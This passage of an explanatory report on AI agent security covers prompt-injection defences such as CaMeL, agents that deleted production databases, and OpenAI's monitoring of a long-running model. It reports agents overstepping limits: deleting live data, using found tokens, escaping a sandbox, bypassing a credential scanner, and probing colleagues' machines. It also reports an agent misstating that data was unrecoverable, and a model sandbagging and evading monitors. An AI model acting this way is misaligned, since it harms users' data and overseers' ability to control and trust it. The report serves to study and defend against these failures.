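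They then specified exactly what a report may contain. In a small follow-up, this blocked both attacks but also two honest reports whose formatting differed. A version that ignored such differences accepted the honest reports and still blocked the attacks, though it was tested in only four runs. A readers label would have helped with this mistake, since the label stays with the secret wherever the program carries it. But someone still has to decide who the permitted readers are.

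Debenedetti and colleagues write in their CaMeL paper that prompt injection is still not solved, and that the work of writing and maintaining policies is an important limitation. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, writes that he has trouble thinking through such policies. An organisation with hundreds of tools would need policies for each one, and Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules to accumulate.

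When a policy cannot settle a case, the system can ask the user, but users tire of being asked, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this known problem and do not claim to have solved it. *Design Patterns* suggests that tracking data explicitly may help designers build better approval requests. For instance, before sending the payroll file, the system could show that the recipient's address came from notes that other people can edit, instead of asking only whether to send it.

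### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

For some requests, the agent cannot know what to do until it has read the data. A user may write "do what my landlord's email asks", and the email may call for a payment, a signature or a phone call. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks lost under CaMeL fail because the program's steps are fixed before any results are available. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for groups of agents, putting each agent under CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better planners reduce the problem but do not remove it.

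Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, including CaMeL co-authors Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, addressed the difficulty in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They applied the design to agents that look at a screen and click, where the next step seems to depend on what has just appeared. They argue that screens are predictable enough for the privileged model to write out the alternatives beforehand, such as what to do if a login page or cookie banner appears. Their programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program is fallback steps that do not run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 percent of frontier models' performance.

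The guarantee is also narrower when the agent operates a computer through its screen. A policy can allow or block an email based on its recipient, but the same click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. A misleading page can therefore steer the agent into a branch of its plan that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks that compare several readings of the same screen, and they expect any such defence to be probabilistic.

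*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a design related to CaMeL. Its planner can adapt more easily than CaMeL's because it chooses one action at a time, while the system hides untrusted results from it behind variable names. But Foerster and colleagues consider both designs fundamentally limited when the untrusted data itself specifies which actions the task requires.

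Planning in advance lets software check the whole plan before anything happens, which is not possible with an ordinary agent. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues translates the plan, which is a program, into a finite set of states and transitions. A model checker then examines every possible path through them for violations of rules about order and completion. One rule requires that every incident ticket the agent opens is later resolved or escalated. This is a liveness property, which no monitor that works by halting the agent can enforce. CaMeLoT can check it because it analyzes the program, and so covers every possible run, while Schneider's theorem applies to mechanisms that watch a single run.

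In a test with seven rules and seven deliberately flawed plans, CaMeLoT caught every flaw and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot enforce, so the test shows how the two systems differ but not how often the difference matters. CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans, because it cannot determine how many times a loop will repeat and has to allow for every number. Even if a plan includes the step "resolve the ticket", the ticketing system may not accept it.

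### Six patterns for less general agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, under the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Their catalogue contains six ways of approaching this:

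| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
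| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | The values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database query |

Map-reduce would suit the refund agent. A model without tools reads each email and returns an order number and one word, "damaged" or "other". Ordinary code then looks up the order and applies the 200-euro cap. A fraudster can still falsely claim that a kettle arrived damaged, but cannot affect another customer's claim or make the agent do anything except consider a refund. The shop gives up flexibility, because the model labels any email about something unforeseen "other".

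### Groups of agents and shared limits

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group in which one agent coordinates, another reads a database and a third sends messages. The coordinator asked the database agent for information about job applicants and put a summary of it in its instruction to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted, so text planted in the database reached the messaging agent's privileged model as a command. The applicants' data then went to an outside address, even though each agent followed its own program. The group ran without additional security policies, so the test covered only control-flow integrity.

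The paper proves that this problem is general. If agents can pass results on freely, then in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool, some user request makes one agent's plan depend on untrusted data. The paper's remedy is to give each agent two input channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On average across five models, attacks on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL around each agent, and never with the two channels.

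A group of agents can also break a limit without any attacker. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the accounts. Either purchase alone would be within the budget, but if both agents buy at the same time, they spend $105,000, and separate monitors around each agent would not detect the overspending.

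In Sterling's design, called Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A component called the meta-agent can read the whole state, and only it can change that state. It checks each proposal against a fixed list of conditions that must always hold. In this example, the condition is that total spending stays at or below 100,000 dollars. If the first agent's proposal arrives first, the meta-agent accepts it, and total spending is then 45,000 dollars. The second proposal would bring the total to 105,000 dollars, so the meta-agent rejects it and records which condition it would have broken.

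Sterling proves two theorems about this design with the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of programming languages. The first is that the conditions hold whatever the agents propose, whether the cause is a model's error, a prompt injection or deliberate sabotage. The second is that the log accurately records every decision in order and that nobody can remove an entry. The budget rule is a safety property, the kind of rule an ordinary monitor can enforce, and the design puts the monitor where it can observe all the spending.

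The proofs do not protect against a badly chosen condition, and Sterling allows a human supervisor to commit changes that violate a condition. The proofs also assume that the surrounding software records outside events correctly. Sterling wrote working code for healthcare billing and for disclosing security flaws, but warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitor to watch for the behaviour that the proofs rule out.

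Tallam's five-plane architecture is meant for all of a company's agents. A reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and four others carry out the decision in the company's networks, identity systems, devices and data stores. The reasoning plane can allow, deny, pause, change, defer or undo an action, narrow its permissions, or pass it to a person.

When one agent delegates to another, the architecture gives the second only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. Suppose a shop manager may issue refunds and change prices, but delegates only refunds to a planning agent. The planning agent passes the job to an agent that can also send advertising. Under this rule, the last agent can only issue refunds. The reasoning plane also tracks earlier steps, so it can stop an agent that has read confidential files from sending anything outside the company.

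The reasoning plane intervenes at seven checkpoints, from forming a plan to writing the audit record, so the software that runs the agent must expose all seven. Tallam argues that the design is correct but does not formally prove it. The design's core program makes each decision in under ten microseconds, and it limited delegated permissions correctly in every trial. Tallam leaves testing the full system on a live agent benchmark to future work.

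Checking an agent's permissions does not replace CaMeL's checks on where data came from, because a planted instruction may ask for something the agent is permitted to do. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own design in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*. Their design attaches a record of permissions to every task and refuses any step without one. The record stops an agent from retrieving another organisation's data, but they rely on detectors and human review to deal with planted text in data the agent may read.

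## The Replit agent that deleted a production database

An agent can do serious damage without any planted text. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. He was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from requests in ordinary language. Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), that he and the agent had spent the previous day rewriting the app's core pages, and that the agent had then deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

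Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a project file called replit.md required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. SaaStr also counts eleven warnings in capital letters. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had run the command "db:push" without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is unclear what he had typed just before.

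The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The lasting damage was small. The records were real, but heise reports that the app was a demo.

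### Instructions, confirmations and permissions

Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in a prompt. Software can also make an agent wait until someone confirms an action, or the agent can lack the permission altogether. The refund agent shows the difference:

| Restriction | For the refund agent | In Lemkin's project | Would it have saved the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | "Never refund more than 200 euros" | Present, in replit.md and in the chat | No, the agent deleted the data anyway |
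| Confirmation step | An employee approves each large refund | None that Lemkin or Masad described | Only if a person had to answer and knew that the data was live |
| Permission the agent does not hold | The refund tool rejects larger amounts | Missing, because the agent could write to the live database | Yes |

At the time, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, which SaaStr writes that it had never imagined. The agent needed a database it could change in order to build the app, and the only one available held the live records. So Replit could not block the agent from changing the live records without first giving it a second database to work on.

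A confirmation step helps less when an agent can skip it. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that push commands change a database to match the program's code and can delete any data that no longer fits. Many tools warn the user first, but when a program runs the command unattended, the error message often names the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to finish its task then adds that option. Madden, who writes for the database toolmaker Prisma, cites a case in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production.

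Prisma now blocks its most destructive command when it detects an AI agent, and tells the agent to ask the user for consent. But the agent itself records that the user has agreed, so the check still depends on the agent reporting the answer truthfully.

### Why the agent's account was poor evidence

The agent correctly told Lemkin that it had deleted the database, but falsely told him that nobody could restore it. He could not tell from the wording which statement was false. SaaStr writes that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, since a user who believed it would have no reason to try restoring the database.

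Masad said one cause of the error was that the agent had no access to the relevant internal documentation. A language model can still produce a fluent answer without it. Lemkin already had reason to doubt the agent, because he had caught it inventing data and reporting false test results.

Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the answers. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that he berated the agent and had it write an apology to Replit's support team. A model questioned this way can easily produce a confession that fits the accusation. The agent wrote the word "panicked" afterwards, and the word does not measure anything that happened inside the model. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) uses the incident to argue that such questioning rarely works and rests on a misunderstanding of what these systems are.

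Better evidence about whether the database could be recovered already existed. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had explained that each saved checkpoint of a Replit app covered the database as well as the code. Neon, which then hosted these databases, kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, and could restore the database to any moment in that period. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. These documents made the agent's claim doubtful, and the restored records disproved it.

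Masad confirmed the deletion, which the agent also acknowledged. The evidence for the exact command and the reason for running it is weaker, because heise's account of both comes from the agent's messages. A database log outside the agent's control could have confirmed the command, but not the reason.

### What Replit changed

Replit introduced separate development and production databases in July 2025, first as a test version for new apps. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit only the development database. It can view live data through a read-only copy, so it can still investigate faults that appear only in production. This separation prevents the kind of deletion Lemkin suffered, regardless of the agent's behavior.

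Live data can still be lost in other ways. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes in the development database to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. If the user renames a column but does not confirm the rename when asked, publishing deletes the column's data. The published app must also be able to write to its own database, and the agent writes the app's code. A faulty clean-up routine could therefore delete customers' records after publication without the agent accessing the database.

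Masad also promised a planning mode, in which the user can discuss changes without the agent making any. This mode protects the project only while it is on, and SaaStr doubts that it is a true code freeze. Access to internal documentation makes the agent less likely to make false statements about recovery but does not rule them out.

According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can restore a production database to a chosen moment within the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. Palmer (2025) announced that Replit also keeps deleted databases for seven days. These measures prevent permanent loss only if someone notices the damage within those periods, and restoring an earlier version discards any data entered after it.

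### Two losses in 2026

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a string that works like a password, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but the agent used it to send one request to the hosting company Railway, which deleted the production volume. Crane writes that this took nine seconds.

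The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing", and Railway's programming interface required no confirmation. He also writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but that it had not made it obvious which type to choose, and the easiest route produced a token that covered the whole account.

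PocketOS kept staging and production separate, as Lemkin's project had not, but the agent could still reach production because it could read a token that worked in both environments. Separating two databases protects the live one only if the agent cannot find a credential for it.

Crane again asked the agent to explain, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request it sent is much better evidence than this explanation, because Crane and Railway published the same command. People can misjudge whether data can be recovered too. Crane believed the backups had vanished with the volume, restored a three-month-old copy, and spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that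 Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters.

Customers could not count on that rescue. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume on the website already had 48 hours to undo it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended that delay to deletions through the API.

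*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes a February 2026 incident in which Claude Code deleted far more than he had asked it to. He was using the agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old file across. The agent unpacked it and then ran "terraform destroy", which deletes everything the file lists. That now included a live course platform with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups were deleted too. Amazon, which hosted the platform, needed 24 hours to restore a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account.

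The agent had announced the command and given a reason, and Grigorev let it run because the reason seemed logical. He would probably also have approved it at a confirmation step that displayed only the command. Madden describes a more informative confirmation step in Prisma's newer software, where the user consents only to the deletions listed in the current plan. A list that named the course database might have alerted Grigorev.

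A permission limit would have helped regardless of what Grigorev noticed. He had put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them apart. With separate setups and credentials, a command aimed at the website could not have deleted the courses. Grigorev blames himself for the incident, including for relying too much on the agent.

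### The cost of tight permissions, and what undo can recover

Grigorev no longer lets his agents run any Terraform commands. He reads every plan and carries it out himself, which is safer but means he again does much of the work he had delegated. Restrictions that take up this much of users' time encourage workarounds. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who accepts the reasons for separate databases still finds them "a little annoying" during active development. A reply suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the arrangement under which Lemkin lost his data. Madden concedes that many developers, especially on small projects, give their agents access to production because it is convenient.

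The usual reply is that an agent can safely have more freedom where its actions are reversible. Neon's databases make changes easy to reverse through branching. A branch begins as a reference to the database at a chosen moment, so creating one does not require a full copy, and changes to the branch don't affect the original. If an agent deletes every table in a branch, a person can discard the branch. Brewster and Chávez describe in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* how Replit combines versioned databases with instant copies of an app's files to make an agent's actions reversible.

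After a few steps, an agent's changes extend beyond the database into the wider computing environment (DAPLab, 2026). DAPLab, a group at Columbia University, has two open-source tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that can save, branch and restore that whole environment, so an agent can try a repair and return to the earlier state if the repair fails.

Railway's 48-hour delay does something similar for a single action. It resembles the edit automata described earlier, because the system holds the deletion back and completes it only if nobody objects. The agent can still delete volumes, which it may need to do for ordinary maintenance, but a mistake causes an interruption instead of data loss.

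A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot delete it. The command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted his automatic backups, so he now keeps additional copies outside Terraform's control. Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it, because an untested backup may be unusable. Each copy takes about 20 to 30 minutes to create and then costs only storage, and the agent keeps all the permissions it needs for its work.

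Restoring a database also cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a sent email, a leaked secret or a payment. If the refund agent sends 5,000 euros to a fraudster, rolling back the shop's records would only erase the evidence of the transfer, so the refund tool still needs its cap.

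## OpenAI's monitoring of a long-running model in internal use

The agents in the database cases did most of their damage with a single command. A model that works alone for days can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model of this kind that the company let its staff use in a limited, monitored way. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

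### What the earlier tests had missed

OpenAI tests its models before staff can use them, but tests meant for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen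 it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers, and a scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then found a way past the scanner, and wrote openly to the user and in its chain of thought that it was doing so.

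OpenAI concludes that checking each action is not enough for long tasks, and that a monitor must also assess where the whole sequence of actions is leading. Schneider's security automata already take earlier events into account, but someone has to write their rules in advance. OpenAI wanted a monitor that could recognise a worrying sequence nobody had listed, and such a monitor's performance can be measured but not proved.

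### The pause and the new safeguards

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. The changes included turning the observed failures into new tests and training the model to remember its instructions better, because OpenAI had found that its models became worse at this during long runs. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

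The fourth change was a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far in the session for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. This leaves the final decision to someone who wants the task finished, though an occasional pause with a stated concern may get more attention than the steady requests Anthropic's paid testers had to answer.

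### What the replay can show

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI reran what it calls "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously pursued misaligned actions. It does not give the number of environments or the share of actions caught. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives three examples of misses:

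- The model started a second copy of OpenAI's programming agent with fewer restrictions than the task needed.
- After noticing that a computing resource had disappeared, it logged in to other machines assigned to its user and tried, without success, to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, it issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before taking effect.

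The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that only a timeout limited the damage in the last example. If the same command had worked on another machine, the monitor would have missed it, so a low severity rating partly reflects luck.

A replay is good evidence that safeguards respond to the kinds of failure that prompted them, but this evidence has gaps. OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same misaligned action. Randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment both change what it does, so a run without an alert may mean that the model took no misaligned action.

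The replay gives much weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI already knew about the replayed failures when it built the safeguards. The number of environments also limits the evidence. Even if a monitor had no serious misses in 20 independent environments, its true rate of serious misses could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The replay also cannot show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work, because the model had misbehaved in every environment chosen.

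OpenAI writes that it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. Mowshowitz infers that less serious ones probably occurred. He mainly objects that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its tendency to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, but not as a lasting solution for a model that keeps trying to escape. OpenAI did retrain the model, and it reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. But it does not report how often the model still made such attempts, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from monitoring.

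### Recall, false positives and rare events

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. Two rates describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of harmful sessions that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. How likely an alert is to be real depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful sessions are.

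Suppose a company runs a million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has 95 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent:

```
true alerts   = 10 × 0.95          = 9.5
false alerts  = 999,990 × 0.001    ≈ 1,000
share real    = 9.5 / 1,009.5      ≈ 0.94 percent
```

Reviewers would have to read about 106 alerts to find each real one. At ten minutes per alert, finding nine or ten harmful sessions would take 168 hours, and reviewers who have dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may also dismiss a real one.

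The same monitor would look excellent on a test set in which half the sessions are harmful. In a set of 1,000 sessions, it would raise on average 475 true alerts and 0.5 false ones, so 99.9 percent of its alerts would be correct.

A second stage can make the alerts manageable. A slower and more careful monitor rechecks only the sessions that the first one flagged. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the true alerts and 2 percent of the false ones:

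| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9 percent |
| After the second stage | 8.6 | 20 | 30 percent |

People can review 29 alerts in less than five hours. However, the second stage lowers overall recall from 95 to 85.5 percent, so about one more harmful session in ten goes unnoticed. The result also depends on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. The harmless sessions it receives already looked suspicious. If it mistakenly confirms 10 percent of them, about 100 false alerts remain and fewer than 8 percent of alerts are real.

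OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents a model released in September, describes a two-stage system for catching users who seek help with biological or cyber attacks. A fast classifier flags messages on those topics, and a reasoning model then selects which responses to block.

A monitor that evaluates each action separately is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a long session. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per action and independent errors, a harmless session of 1,000 actions has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Evaluating the session as a whole reduces this problem, but the monitor must still evaluate it several times along the way to intervene before it ends.

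### Auto-review in Codex

Another way to reduce false alarms is to judge fewer actions. Codex, the OpenAI programming agent that Bolin describes, can do most of its work inside a sandbox without anyone's approval. It needs permission for actions outside, such as contacting a blocked website, changing a file outside its folder or running a command with elevated permissions. The usual arrangement is to ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how a second agent can answer instead:

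1. Codex requests approval for one exact action.
2. The reviewing agent receives the request and a compact transcript, with the user's messages, Codex's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results. It does not receive the chain of thought. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything.
3. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason.
4. An approved action goes ahead. After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer way or ask the user.
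5. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, the software stops the agent's turn.

A user can approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent as its blocking monitor. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, which can lead it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The monitor only has to decide whether an action should run.

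OpenAI illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued in a safer way. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who would have had to answer all 720 requests without the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions. It denied 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection in three attack categories, and 90.2 percent when they added other categories, such as destructive deletions. They regard many of the additional misses as too minor to matter.

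The limit on denials keeps an agent from retrying indefinitely. Even so, if recall is 90.3 percent and errors are independent, a harmful request has a 26 percent chance of being approved within three consecutive attempts, so the agent's own conduct also matters. In a later OpenAI test, where each run began just after a denial, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

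Auto-review has no effect on actions that the sandbox already allows. It also can't stop a model that escapes through a flaw in the sandbox, as happened in the speedrun, because the model makes no request for it to review. Users can weaken it further by approving whole classes of commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. The researchers call for additional monitoring, including of the chain of thought, to detect a model that hides its intentions.

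OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company combines these controls for its own staff. OpenAI requires the sandbox, turns on auto-review, lets Codex reach expected internet addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Allowing expected addresses does not depend on the reviewer's judgment, but approving unfamiliar ones does.

### Monitoring employees' coding agents

OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' Codex sessions for misalignment before Astra. The Hugging Face incident arose in evaluations where such monitors were not running. After it, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of Astra's internal tool use, including evaluations and training runs. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought together with its actions, inputs and outputs. Other alerts can wait, but the most urgent ones page the security team, and people can stop the work.

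OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that only false alarms and synthetic tests have triggered level 4.

The system card estimates how often each level occurs from a simulation instead of live alerts. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from inside the company, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce that turn. Another model imitated the tools. The monitor then graded the results:

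| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46 percent of tasks | 13.62 percent of tasks |
| 3 | 73 flags (0.135 percent) | 34 flags (0.063 percent) |
| 4 | None | None |

In one of Astra's level 3 cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used the token to read Slack messages without asking for permission. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had also used a token it found while working on something else.

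Grading reduces the workload much as a second stage does. Astra's lower-level flags cover about 7,400 tasks, too many for people to examine closely, but a small team could read all 34 serious ones. This works only if the monitor grades serious cases correctly. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage covertly, the model sometimes avoided the priority level that pages the security team.

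The drop from 73 to 34 flags may also overstate any improvement in behaviour, because OpenAI identified misalignment by judging the chain of thought, and its other tests found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. If the monitor were half as likely to recognise serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, most of the difference would disappear. Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, but excluding those runs did not remove the difference in serious flags.

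### How far reasoning text can be trusted

The Replit agent explained itself after the deletion, in answer to accusing questions. A chain of thought is potentially better evidence because the model writes it before acting, and may need it in order to act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it produces. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text, so a calculation with enough successive steps must pass through the chain of thought. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

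On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which helps a monitor but isn't reliable. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reasoning text can reveal misbehaviour, but that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning may have happened inside the model's layers without being written down. If the shop's refund agent writes "this claim is false but I will pay it", the monitor has good reason to hold the payment, but a harmless-looking justification would not be enough to justify removing the 200-euro cap.

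The position paper warned that later training could weaken this source of evidence. Rewarding a model only for correct results may let its reasoning drift from readable language, and rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable may make it less truthful. Models with new designs might also reason without text. The paper left open whether the most serious harms always require long reasoning.

OpenAI's September measurements showed that Astra relies less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems that each model could solve 50% of the time without writing out any reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, that difficulty was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included some of the problems.

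Astra can also control the wording of its reasoning more closely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI asked the models to follow instructions about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to hide something in it, though this test does not measure concealment.

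OpenAI tested what the reasoning adds by comparing monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. On average across its tests, monitors still did considerably better with access to the reasoning. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra often wrote little or nothing. Its actions were easier to interpret, but not enough to make up for this. The monitor with access to everything also generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

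Results were less favourable when Astra had a reason to hide something. In one test, OpenAI instructed the model to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present. The monitor's recall then fell substantially, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also read the model's actions still caught every attack.

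Seeing a model's actions helps less when the model does badly on purpose, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the reasoning recognised fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of the company's regular monitoring system, which also sees the actions, caught almost none from either model. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes. His concern is about actual use, while the tests show only what Astra can do when instructed.

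One result supports the position paper's central argument. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing programming work. Astra needed written reasoning to solve these problems, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the secret work. Hard reasoning therefore still seems difficult to hide. But as models learn to do more without written reasoning, fewer harmful tasks will require reasoning that a monitor can read.

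Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, it must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in it, and the text must add something that the actions do not show. A monitor can miss harmful behaviour even in readable text, because the agent's reasoning may persuade it, as happened at Anthropic.

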